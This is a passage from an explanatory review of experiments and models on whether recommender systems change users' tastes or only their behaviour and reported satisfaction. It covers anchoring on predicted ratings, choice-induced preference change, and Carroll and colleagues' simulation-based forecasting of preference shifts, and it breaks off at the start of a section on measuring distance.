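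Experiments on individual users also miss any effect that reaches everybody. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to see. Suppose ranking has led comedians to make angrier jokes. People with ranked feeds and people with chronological feeds would both see them, and both groups might come to enjoy them, in which case comparing the groups would show no difference.

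### Recommendations as information about films

The MovieLens experiment is closer to the question of taste because it concerns entertainment. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) asked why people watch the films a recommender suggests. People may learn from a recommendation only that a film exists, or they may also learn how much they would like it.

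To separate these effects, the researchers randomized which films the film site MovieLens recommended to each user. They also asked users what they expected of films they had not yet seen. In the trial's registration, *The Value of Recommender Systems*, Aridor (2021) planned to run it from March to October 2021 and to compare the recommended films with a control group of films, holding each person's preferences fixed.

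Recommendations increased viewing by more than exposure alone could explain. They changed what people believed about a film, and those beliefs affected what they watched, particularly among less experienced users. *The Economics of Recommender Systems (2022)*, an earlier version of the paper, also reports that recommendations made people less uncertain about the films they had been most unsure of, and led them to look for more information.

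A change in belief can look just like a change in taste. Suppose a woman thinks a Western is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8 to her. She expects 5 on average, so she watches a comedy she knows is worth 6. If a recommendation convinces her that the Western is worth 8, she will watch it instead. Her viewing record will then show a Western instead of a comedy, even though what she wants from a film hasn't changed.

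However, the experiment doesn't show that tastes stayed fixed, and its design would make some changes hard to detect. If a recommended Western gave the woman a taste for the genre, she would also become more interested in any Westerns among the control films, so comparing the two sets of films would miss part of the change. The main results concern beliefs and viewing, not how satisfied people were with the films afterwards.

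### Learning about a user or changing one

Recommenders also learn about their users, which can be even harder to distinguish from a change in taste, as with the bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues studied.

The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms from April 29 to May 6, 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group saw a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the second.

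Total use rose by about 2 percent that week, alongside the rise of almost 15 percent in late-night use. These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder. The researchers estimate that late-night use almost doubled among those who saw one because of the boost. Total use remained about 1 percent higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

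Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos for its recommender to detect that they liked them. Their responses to the reminder supplied the missing data, and the recommender changed their feeds accordingly. On this account, the reminders did not change people's taste for celebrity videos.

A platform's logs may not show which of these happened. Imagine a user who normally gets 8 celebrity videos a day and watches 4 of them:

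| What happens next | Videos shown | Videos watched | Share watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| The recommender learns that the user likes celebrity videos | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| The recommender learns which celebrity videos the user likes | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| The user comes to like celebrity videos more | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| The user comes to like them more, and the recommender responds | 12 | 9 | 75% |

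The third and fourth rows are identical. A recommender that learned both lessons would also produce the last row, even if the user's taste hadn't changed. Only the second row is clearly the recommender's effect, because the user gets more celebrity videos but is no more likely to watch each one.

Luo and colleagues looked for a pattern like the second row across 38 categories of video. The share of recommendations grew most for categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's earlier feeds. People watched a larger share of the videos in almost every category, but the increase was not significantly larger in the categories related to celebrities. If the reminders had given people a taste for celebrities, the increase should have been largest there. The researchers attribute the general rise to better choices of videos within each category. They can't fully rule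 out that people had become fonder of the platform as a whole, but this is less likely because viewing of live streams, which the video recommender doesn't control, did not increase.

This is reasonable evidence that the recommender adapted, but an undiscovered interest in celebrity videos doesn't explain the details well. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the average user in the boosted group got one extra celebrity video every five or six days, but more than one extra gaming video every day. As the researchers had predicted, celebrity recommendations increased most among people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, but the differences between groups of users were not statistically significant.

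Another possible explanation is that some people started staying up later during the campaign and kept doing so. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so it would then have shown them more of what people watch at night, even though their tastes were the same and it had learned nothing new about them. The live-stream figures count against this explanation too, unless there is little to watch live late at night.

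Even with random assignment, 200,000 users and two months of detailed logs, the researchers could not completely separate a change in the system from a change in its users. They measured only behavior. Asking both groups to rate the same videos, as in the tests described earlier, would have measured taste more directly.

### Opinions and tastes

The experiments differ in what the researchers measured about users, and few have a main finding about satisfaction:

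| Experiment | What researchers measured | Main finding about satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | Opinions, knowledge and behavior | None |
| Ranking switched on or off on X | Opinions, follows and use | No significant change in life satisfaction |
| Slanted recommendations from YouTube | Opinions | None |
| Hostile posts reranked on X | Feelings about political parties | None |
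| Three feeds on Bluesky | Beliefs about social norms | Calmer feeds did not hurt users' experience |
| Films on MovieLens | Beliefs and viewing | None |
| Bedtime reminders | Behavior | None |

The evidence is fairly good that recommenders can change people's opinions, though only slightly over a few weeks. X's ranking shifted views on current issues by about a tenth of a standard deviation among people who were new to it. It did not change their party loyalties, and removing a ranked feed had no detectable effect on opinions on any of the three platforms.

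None of these experiments directly tests whether recommendations change people's tastes in content, because none compared how people with different recommendation histories valued the same items. The best reason to expect such changes comes from psychology. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models (2022)* reviews the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, the more often people had seen a product's proportions, the more attractive they rated them. The effect was smaller, at 0.03 points per additional exposure, when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

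The effect is well established, but according to the paper, research that controls for what people have already seen does not directly apply to recommenders. People can skip what they dislike in a feed, and the recommender may then stop showing it before they get used to it.

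## Evidence that recommendations change what people report

A person's answer to a satisfaction question can change even if what they want does not. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers showed people a false prediction of how much they would like something and then asked them to rate it.

### Predicted ratings as anchors

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked MovieLens users to rate films they had already rated. Sami (2009) reports in *Lecture 11*, a summary for University of Michigan students, that users repeated their old rating about 60 percent of the time. They were more consistent when the site displayed their old rating as its "prediction". When the displayed prediction was one point above or below the old rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

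These people were rating films from memory, so the false number may have filled gaps in what they remembered. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) by having people rate something new right after watching it. Their earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), gives the details.

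In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most saw a message saying that a recommender expected them to rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. The researchers had assigned these numbers at random. Some saw the message before the episode and others afterwards, but always before they gave their own rating.

| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" | Difference |
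|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, with a warning that the system was at an early stage | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. People who saw a prediction of "4.5" rated it 0.70 higher on average than people who saw "1.5", a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who saw "4.5" would give a higher rating than a random person who saw "1.5" about 69 times in 100.

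The effect was about as large when the number appeared after the episode, too late to change how much people enjoyed watching it. Adomavicius and colleagues therefore conclude that the number mainly affects people as they decide on their answer. But with only about 30 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate additional effect of seeing the number first.

The second experiment used a real recommendation algorithm to pick a show that each person hadn't seen. Relative to the algorithm's true prediction, people who saw a prediction 1.5 points too high rated their show 0.52 points higher than people who saw one 1.5 points too low. An accurate prediction had no effect on the average rating. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had distorted by up to 1.5 points. Ratings moved by 0.35 points for each point of distortion, compared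 with about 0.2 points in the television experiments. The correlation between distortion and rating ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals.

The warning in the last row of the table told people that the system was still in development and its prediction was tentative. Adomavicius and colleagues found no significant effect in the group that saw it and inferred that anchoring depends on how reliable people think the system is. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The effect was 0.45 points smaller with the warning. That difference could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about 0.35, going by the published averages and standard deviations. The workshop paper gives the effect with the warning as 0.16 standard deviations, but its own figures imply about 0.27.

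These shifts may not be purely in reporting, since someone who sees "4.5" may come to think better of the show. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), by the same researchers, found that randomly chosen ratings changed how much people would pay for songs, which suggests that the numbers affect more than survey answers. A direct test would check whether viewers who saw the higher number are also more likely to watch another episode once the number is off the screen.

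### Removing the bias

Anchoring makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a system predicts 4 stars for a film that a user would otherwise give 3. At the rate found for jokes, the user gives it 3.35, so the prediction appears wrong by 0.65 stars instead of 1. If the system then learns only from ratings like this one, its next prediction is still 0.35 stars too high, and the one after that about 0.12. The error fades, but more slowly than it would with unbiased ratings.

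*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores two remedies. Correcting the ratings afterwards with an algorithm worked poorly, probably because the size of the effect differs so much between people and items. Changing what people see when they give their ratings worked better with some designs than with others. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) continued this work on displays.

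The simplest design shows recommended items without predicted ratings. In controlled experiments, such lists had no discernible effect on how people later rated the items, but adding predicted ratings to the lists biased people's ratings again.

Most feeds, including TikTok's, are like the lists without numbers in that they don't show users predicted ratings, so this kind of anchoring can't explain much of the agreement between engagement and satisfaction there. Feeds do display like counts and view counts, which may have a weaker effect of the same kind. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared, and the comments' final scores were 25 percent higher on average. If high like counts lead people both to keep watching a video and to say they enjoyed it, the counts would make engagement and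 satisfaction agree across videos.

### Choosing something and then liking it more

A feed can also affect later ratings through the choices people make on it. Franklin and colleagues argue that behavior often comes before a preference and helps to cause it. They cite *How actions create – not just reveal – preferences* (2008), in which the psychologists Dan Ariely and Michael Norton argue that people work out what they like partly by remembering what they have done, even when they did it for an accidental reason. A man who watched a woodworking video because nothing else was on the screen may later conclude that he likes woodworking.

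In a classic 1956 experiment, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household products, let them choose one of two products to keep, and then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings tended to go up for the chosen product and down for the rejected one. Brehm proposed that people feel uncomfortable about what they gave up, and justify the choice to themselves by exaggerating the difference between the two products.

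In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this pattern would appear even if choosing had no effect on anyone's preferences. Suppose a woman gives two toasters 3 stars each, but her ratings are imprecise and she really values one at 3.2 and the other at 2.8. She will probably choose the one she values more. When she rates them again, her answers will on average be 3.2 and 2.8. Her choice revealed a difference that already existed, but because her first ratings were equal, the gap of 0.4 looks like a change in preference.

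This error can be large. Let the true values of items have a standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and let each rating add independent noise with a standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If both follow a bell curve, and people always choose the better of two items with the same first rating, the expected gap between the second ratings is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_v \sigma_e}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

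With $\sigma_v = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.5$, this is about half a point on the rating scale. These ratings are fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two occasions.

Researchers can address the problem by having a second group rate everything twice before choosing. Any gap in that group's second ratings must come from imprecise ratings rather than choice, so researchers can subtract it from the gap in the first group.

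Another approach is to make the choice uninformative about people's existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, led people to believe that they were choosing between two hidden holiday destinations, then told them which one they had supposedly picked. People rated that destination higher than before, but not when a computer had made the choice.

In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined about 40 studies whose designs avoided the error and found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Sharot and colleagues followed up with people who had chosen between holiday destinations and still found an effect two and a half to three years later. An effect that lasts this long looks more like a change in preferences than a change in reporting.

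So choosing an option seems to make people value it more, but the effect is probably smaller in a feed than in these experiments. The experiments used hard choices between two similar options, and the effect disappeared when people didn't choose for themselves. Picking a video from a page of thumbnails resembles such a choice, but letting the next one play hardly does.

### Changed expectations and rating scales

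Satisfaction depends partly on what people expected. If their expectations gradually catch up with what a service gives them, their answers will drift even though the service and their preferences stay the same. A simple model of the answer at time $t$ is

$$a_t = v_t - k\,(E_t - E_0)$$

where $v_t$ is the value of the feed to the user, $E_t$ is what the user has come to expect, and $k$ is how strongly expectations affect the answer, between 0 and 1.

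Take the woman whose old feed was worth 2 to her and whose new feed of prank videos was worth 1 at first. Suppose her tastes never change and $k$ is 0.6. Her answer falls from 2 to 1 in the first week, then climbs back to 1.6 as her expectations drop from 2 to 1, although the feed is no better. A company watching the survey would think it had repaired most of the damage.

However, her answer never gets back above 2. Lower expectations can hide most of a loss, but they can't turn it into a gain, as a change in her preferences did earlier. Expectations also rise when the feed improves, which makes the survey understate the improvement. If a better feed raised its value to her from 2 to 3, her answer would eventually settle at 2.4. Changed expectations therefore tend to make satisfaction scores change less, and are not a good explanation for engagement and satisfaction rising together.

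People's use of the rating scale can change too. Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, found that people on MovieLens and another rating site, WikiLens, tended to give a high rating after a high one and a low rating after a low one. The effect faded as more ratings came in between, so it matters when someone rates dozens of films in a row, but much less on a platform that asks a typical user one question every few weeks. Cosley and colleagues found that people gave more favorable ratings when choosing between like and dislike than when using a scale with more points, so a company that switches to a like-or-dislike question could record higher satisfaction even if its users are no more satisfied.

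Users may also learn to treat ratings as instructions. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a system that keeps learning may lead its users to learn behavior that suits its objective. For example, a user who has noticed that five-star ratings bring more similar videos may give a mediocre cooking video five stars to get more cooking videos.

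Survey researchers can partly correct for changed standards by asking everyone to rate the same short descriptions of other people. Gary King and colleagues (2004) used these "anchoring vignettes" to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher, but they also rated the people in the vignettes higher. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the order reversed. A platform could describe an imaginary user who finds something worth watching on half of her visits, and ask people every few months how satisfied she is. If their ratings rise, their standards have probably fallen. Ratings of actual videos would be less informative because they would also depend on the raters' tastes.

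### How large a shift would matter

If everybody became equally generous, the correlation between engagement and ratings across items would stay the same. To create a correlation, a reporting shift has to be larger for the items that people engage with more. Suppose honest answers had nothing to do with engagement, but each standard deviation of extra engagement inflated a person's rating by $b$ standard deviations. The correlation would then be

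$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

To produce the workshop's typical correlation of 0.2, $b$ would have to be about 0.2. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, that is a fifth of a star. The correlation of 0.4 for Meta's survey model would require 0.44 stars.

Anchoring could be that strong on a site that displays its predictions. If the predictions have a standard deviation of half a star, and each extra star in a prediction raises the user's rating by 0.35 stars, even worthless predictions would have a correlation of about 0.17 with the ratings. At the lower rate from the television experiments, the correlation would be about 0.1. This kind of anchoring can't occur on a feed that doesn't display predictions.

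Self-justification could account for part of the correlation across items, but probably not most of it. If people chose half of the items they saw, and choosing raised the ratings of those items 0.4 standard deviations above the rejected ones, the correlation between choice and rating would be about 0.2, which looks large enough to explain the correlation across items. But the effect on a single rating is smaller, because researchers usually average many choices per person before they calculate that 0.4, which removes noise. Platforms also mostly survey people about videos they watched, which leaves few rejected videos in the comparison.

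Comparisons between policies are more easily distorted because the differences are so small. On Twitter, people preferred tweets from the engagement timeline by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, one person in 17 giving an extra star would produce the same difference. If 40 percent of answers were high beforehand, Meta's 5.4 percent increase in high ratings on Reels also corresponds to a shift of about 0.06 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect in the sitcom experiment.

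A general change in how generously people rate can't explain the Twitter result, because each participant rated tweets from both timelines in random order. In a randomized test like Meta's, only a shift caused by the new ranking would affect the comparison, and standards have little time to change in a short test. Companies have more reason to be careful with satisfaction scores that they track over several years, because there is no control group and users have had plenty of time to get used to what the service gives them.

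## Estimating preference shifts before a recommender is deployed

In the experiments described so far, researchers exposed people to a policy and then measured the effects. A company worried that a new recommender will change its users' tastes would rather know before launch. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such changes from records that platforms already keep, an idea they had outlined in a shorter paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021).

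In the simulations of feedback loops and tampering described earlier, researchers hand-wrote the rules for how users change. Carroll and colleagues learn those rules from data. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) uses their work as its example of this approach and contrasts it with borrowing an existing model from psychology or from research on how opinions spread.

### From choices to preferences

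The data consist of the slate, or list of items, that each user saw at each step and the item they chose from it. Users' preferences aren't in the data, and neither are the beliefs, moods and habits that affect how those preferences change.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. A choice model then converts preferences into the probability of choosing each item. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit, a standard formula in economics:

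$$P(x \mid s, u) = \frac{e^{\beta\, x^{\top} u}}{\sum_{y \in s} e^{\beta\, y^{\top} u}}$$

Here $s$ is the slate, $x^{\top}u$ is again the item's value to the user, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks the most valuable item. At $\beta = 0$ the user chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is very large the user almost always picks the most valuable item.

Since the network is unsure of the user's preferences, its prediction averages over the possibilities:

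$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u_{t+1} = u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

The woman from the earlier example at first valued documentaries at 3 and prank videos at 1, and later valued them at 1 and 5. Suppose the network assigns a 70 percent probability to her still having her original preferences and 30 percent to her having the later ones. She sees one video of each kind, and $\beta$ is 1. She would choose the documentary 88 percent of the time with her original preferences and 2 percent of the time with the later ones, so the network predicts a 62 percent chance that she chooses it. If she picks the prank video, an ideal observer would lower the probability that she still has her original preferences from 70 to 22 percent.

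Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices people actually made. The training data doesn't include their preferences, but the network can only predict a choice by outputting preferences and passing them through the choice model. It therefore has to learn to infer preferences from past choices and to predict how preferences tend to change after different slates.

### Simulating an untried policy

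With a trained network, a company can forecast preferences under a policy that nobody has deployed:

1. Take a user's recorded slates and choices up to the present. For a new user, start with an empty history.
2. Give the history to the network, which outputs a distribution over the user's next preferences.
3. Give the same history to the new policy, which produces the next slate.
4. Use the choice model to calculate the probability of each item in that slate, and draw one at random as the simulated choice.
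5. Add the slate and the choice to the history, and return to step 2 until the simulation reaches the chosen horizon.
6. Run the whole simulation many times and average the predicted preferences at each step.

Running the same loop with a baseline policy gives a second forecast, and the difference between the two is the estimated induced preference shift. Errors can build up over a long horizon because each simulated choice becomes part of the history used to make the next prediction.

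An individual's predicted preferences can also change because the network has learned more about that person. Suppose half of 100 new users like documentaries and half like prank videos, and nobody's tastes change. The network starts by predicting 50–50 for everyone, and after a few choices it predicts each user's preference with near certainty. If its probabilities are accurate, the average across all 100 users stays at 50–50. A change in the average is therefore better evidence that tastes have changed than a change in one person's estimate.

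Forecasts that start from the present miss any shifts that have already happened. If the woman already loves prank videos, a forecast may show her preferences staying the same under every policy. Carroll and colleagues train another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from later choices. A third network starts from that estimate and simulates how the user would have developed if a different policy had been used from the start. The estimate leaves out the user's initial beliefs and habits, which also influenced what came next.

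### The simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so that they could compare its estimates with the users' true preferences. They represented types of content as 36 directions around a circle, ten degrees apart, and each user's preferences as a direction on the same circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. A slate is a mixture of types, and the user must always choose something from it.

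The users' preferences started around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The rule for how preferences change adapts *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose what to like. At each step, a simulated user tends to adopt preferences that would give them more enjoyment from the feed they expect. They also judge the resulting choices by their current preferences, which get 90 percent of the weight.

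Users expect the most common type of content in their current feed to take up an even larger share of future feeds. If a feed is two-thirds prank videos and one-third documentaries, they expect future feeds to be about 89 percent prank videos. A recommender can therefore change what users like by changing what they expect to see.

Carroll and colleagues also made users more predictable in two regions of the circle, with $\beta$ peaking at 1 around 80 degrees and at 4 around 270 degrees. By the logit formula, someone choosing from an even mixture of all types would get an average value of about 0.45 per item at the first peak and 0.86 at the second. A policy that maximizes engagement can therefore gain a lot by moving people to 270 degrees. In the simulation, a policy trained by reinforcement learning did this, and a myopic policy had the same effect more weakly. With random recommendations,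 preferences drifted toward 80 degrees instead. Because the researchers designed the environment so that shifting preferences would increase engagement, these results don't indicate how often it does so on real platforms.

Carroll and colleagues trained the networks on data from other policies. They generated 10,000 sequences of ten steps, using 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. In half of the sequences, every slate concentrated on one randomly chosen part of the circle. In the other half, the user saw an even mixture 80 percent of the time and a concentrated slate otherwise.

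### How accurate the estimates were

The benchmark was exact inference using the true rules for how users changed. No method given only slates and choices can be expected to do better. The network predicted a user's next preferences about as well as the benchmark did, and it came close when working backward to estimate initial preferences.

Carroll and colleagues then gave the network a choice model with incorrect values of $\beta$ around the circle. Its estimates were still similar to the benchmark, but they got worse as the errors in $\beta$ grew. The network predicted choices better when the choice model was more accurate, so a company could try several choice models on real data and keep the one that predicts choices best.

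The researchers also forecast how preferences would develop under purely random recommendations. Averaged over 1,000 simulated histories, the forecast looked similar to what happened to 1,000 of the "real" simulated users. This is encouraging, but the random policy wasn't very different from what was in the training data. It always showed an even mixture, which was also the most common slate in half of that data.

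Results were worse on harder tasks. Estimates of how particular users' preferences would have developed under random recommendations from the start were generally somewhat less accurate. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model to score engagement-maximizing policies, some scores differed substantially from the true ones, although both sets of scores ranked the policies in the same order.

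### Stronger preferences or less random choices

Preferences and choice consistency are hard to separate because the logit formula contains only their product. Suppose a man choosing between a woodworking video and a comedy picks woodworking 73 percent of the time in January and 88 percent of the time in June:

| | Extra value of woodworking | $\beta$ | Chance of choosing woodworking |
|---|---|---|---|
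| January | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| June, if he likes woodworking more | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| June, if he chooses less randomly | 1 | 2 | 88% |

Perhaps woodworking has gained value for him, or perhaps he now reads titles more carefully and makes fewer mistakes. The formula predicts the same choices from every possible slate whether all of his preferences double in strength or $\beta$ doubles, so more clicks would not distinguish the two explanations. Whether an analyst finds a shift in preferences depends on whether they assume that $\beta$ or the preferences stayed constant. This is an instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's result on the limits of behavioral evidence.

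Carroll and colleagues rule out this ambiguity by making all preferences equally strong, so users differ only in which type they like best. A user's choices from an even mixture then center on their favorite type, whatever the value of $\beta$. This probably helps explain why moderate errors in $\beta$ did little harm.

The choice model matters more when a feed is lopsided. Suppose a user's favorite type is 90 degrees away from the type her feed mostly shows, her choices center halfway between those types, and her true $\beta$ is 1. If an analyst assumes $\beta$ is 2, the estimate that best fits her choices puts her favorite only 77 degrees away from the feed's main type. Because the analyst overestimates how carefully she chooses, he takes her frequent choices of that type as evidence that she likes it. A company could then conclude that the recommender had pulled her tastes toward the feed's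 main type when they hadn't changed.

Scattered choices are also ambiguous, because they may come from people with one taste who choose carelessly or from people with several tastes who choose consistently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different distributions over preferences can produce exactly the same choices. They restricted the network's output to a blend of four bell-shaped curves around the circle. This was enough to recover good estimates in their simulation, but real preferences may not have such a simple form.

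Researchers could also try to learn the choice model from the data. Carroll and colleagues considered a standard algorithm that learns both the choice model and how a person's hidden state changes, but it assumes that the change is linear and that the size of the state is known. Neither assumption seemed realistic for people. A single choice model may not suit everyone. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera examine the common practice of giving all simulated users the same choice model, and look for differences in how people actually choose.

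Ratings of a fixed set of items would provide some of the missing information. They can show how strongly someone likes each item, if researchers correct for changes in how people use the scale.

### What the training data must contain

A network can't learn how people would respond to recommendations they never get. If a platform shows opera only to opera lovers, its logs contain no evidence about whether other people would come to enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues hope that real data from many policies will cover enough cases. They also expect real users to be harder to model than simulated ones, because real users' preferences depend on their beliefs about the world as well as what they expect from the feed.

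The data also need to include the information the old recommender had about each user. Suppose a platform shows more prank videos to people who have searched for them, but the searches are missing from the training data. These people will see more prank videos and later choose more of them, so the network may wrongly predict that watching pranks creates a taste for them. Random variation in what people see helps prevent this mistake.

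*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that platforms also record the items they could have shown but didn't, with the relative probability of showing each. If an algorithm picked between two videos partly by chance, researchers can compare people who happened to get one with people who happened to get the other. The comparison works even when unrecorded traits influenced people's tastes as well as which two videos the algorithm was choosing between. The method measures the effects of what people saw, but researchers would still need a model of preferences to explain those effects.

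### Work on real platforms since 2022

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) forecasts how real users would respond to a new policy and compares the forecast with what happened. New users of YouTube Music pick artists they like from a list that changes as they choose. The researchers trained simulated users on logs from the old policy for choosing which artists to show, then used them to test a policy that favored artists people were likely to pick. YouTube Music later launched the new policy.

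| | Number of users | Change in artists picked | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 200,000 | +1.36% | −1.02% |
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% | −1.25% |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% | −0.78% |

The simulation came closer to the results after launch than the live experiment did, although those results fell within the live experiment's margins of error. Hsu and colleagues attribute this success partly to varied training data and to the new policy not being radically different from the old one. In a later test, the simulation also ranked three versions of another policy in the same order as a large live experiment did. This is weak evidence, because a random ordering would match one time in six.

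These forecasts cover behavior during a single sign-up session. They also depend on people's initial tastes, which Hsu and colleagues infer from the artists each person played most in their first weeks on the service. If early recommendations gave someone a taste for jazz, this method would hide the shift by treating that person as having liked jazz from the start. The researchers note that recommendations affect early listening, but expect searches and the system's own exploration to weaken this effect over time.

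Netflix has built a model closer to the one in the 2022 paper. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses 35 days of viewing by about two million American subscribers. A network summarizes each person's viewing history as a current preference state, and a logit model converts that state into the probability of watching each of about 7,000 titles or nothing. Recommended titles get a bonus, which the researchers estimate from partly random variation in what Netflix recommends.

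The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix recommended one category of titles more often and others less often. They measured where viewing went when some titles became less prominent, and the model's predictions correlated with the results at 0.86. This is strong evidence that the model can predict how changing recommendations affects what people choose to watch.

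The work by Zielnicki and colleagues is weaker evidence about changes in taste. They discuss the old problem in economics of telling whether past choices cause later ones or both reflect lasting tastes, but say they are more interested in modeling how preferences evolve. They simulated other recommenders and estimated that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 percent. But they don't report simulating how months of different recommendations would change people's preference states, as the loop above would.

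Their model's estimate of taste could also include the influence of past recommendations. The researchers compared how often people watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how often the average person would watch it without a recommendation. About 51 percent of the difference came from Netflix recommending titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. If earlier recommendations helped make those people more likely to watch, the 51 percent includes that effect.

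Newer simulators use richer models of users, but researchers have tested them less directly against changes in real users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts engagement from a user's history. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in the history to one star, the predictions changed accordingly. They also ran the simulator for ten rounds with different recommendation policies. They call it a useful proxy for training policies, not an oracle of human behavior. The test with altered ratings shows that the predictions depend on past ratings, but not that real users would change in the same way.

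*SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to simulate users. Researchers showed 50 of these simulated users only action and horror films and asked them to rate 500 random films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Ratings for action and horror films tended to rise, particularly after 20 pages. This resembles the mere-exposure effect in people, but language models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce the effect without getting its size right. The researchers say the result needs further validation.

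Outside researchers can't run a platform's policy on their own computers, which is another obstacle to using the simulation loop. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) suggests a partial solution. Several bots first watch the same videos, so that YouTube infers the same tastes for all of them. Some then choose among the recommendations by fixed rules, while another continues to imitate a real user. Comparing the bots separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the user's choices. Bots like these could show researchers which slates a policy produces after a given history, but they have no tastes of their own, so they can't show how a user's preferences would shift.

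None of these projects forecast a change in preferences and then checked the forecast on real people. The data needed for even a rough check is often missing. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) studied six months of logs from a news app that asks people to state their interests when they sign up and lets them revise them later, but the app's user table stores only the current version. If it kept dated copies, researchers could at least compare predicted changes with the changes users made to their stated interests.

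## Penalizing preference shifts, and whose preferences set the standard

A company that can forecast how a recommender will change its users still has to decide which changes are bad. Few people would trust a company to write down which preferences people ought to have. Carroll and colleagues suggested a more modest standard in 2022. Designers list some preference changes they are willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and become more suspicious of a policy the further it moves people from those shifts. No such list will be complete, so some harmless policies will look suspicious.

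### Two baselines

The simplest option is to count no shift as safe. The user's initial preferences are then the baseline, and every later change counts against the recommender.

This assumes that the starting preferences deserve protection. But somebody who joins a video app may have spent years on another one. If the woman in the earlier example had picked up her taste for prank videos there, the new app would treat that taste as part of her baseline and protect it. Carroll and colleagues can estimate what users preferred when a platform's records began, but not before that.

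Their second baseline is how a user's preferences would have shifted under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, the baseline would be how people's tastes would develop if people could see everything available, take it all in and choose freely. Nobody can collect data on such people, but random recommendations at least prevent the recommender from steering users.

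Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind this promising but say that "the execution is lacking", and a random feed is a strange model of how preferences would change naturally, because it depends on what people happen to upload. If nine in ten new videos are pranks, nine in ten videos in the feed will be too, and viewers might come to like pranks just because they are familiar. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random recommendations moved users' preferences a long way. The random baseline is one particular alternative recommender, whereas people without a recommender would also search, ask friends or close the app.

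European law may have created a more realistic alternative. Trattner (2026), in the opinion piece *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. A platform could invite a random sample of users to switch to that version and track how their tastes develop. The sample would have to be random because people who choose such a feed themselves probably differ from everyone else. A feed without profiling would have its own slant, perhaps toward whatever is popular, but people might actually use it.

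### Measuring the distance

The distance between a policy and a baseline is the step-by-step comparison described earlier, written as a formula:

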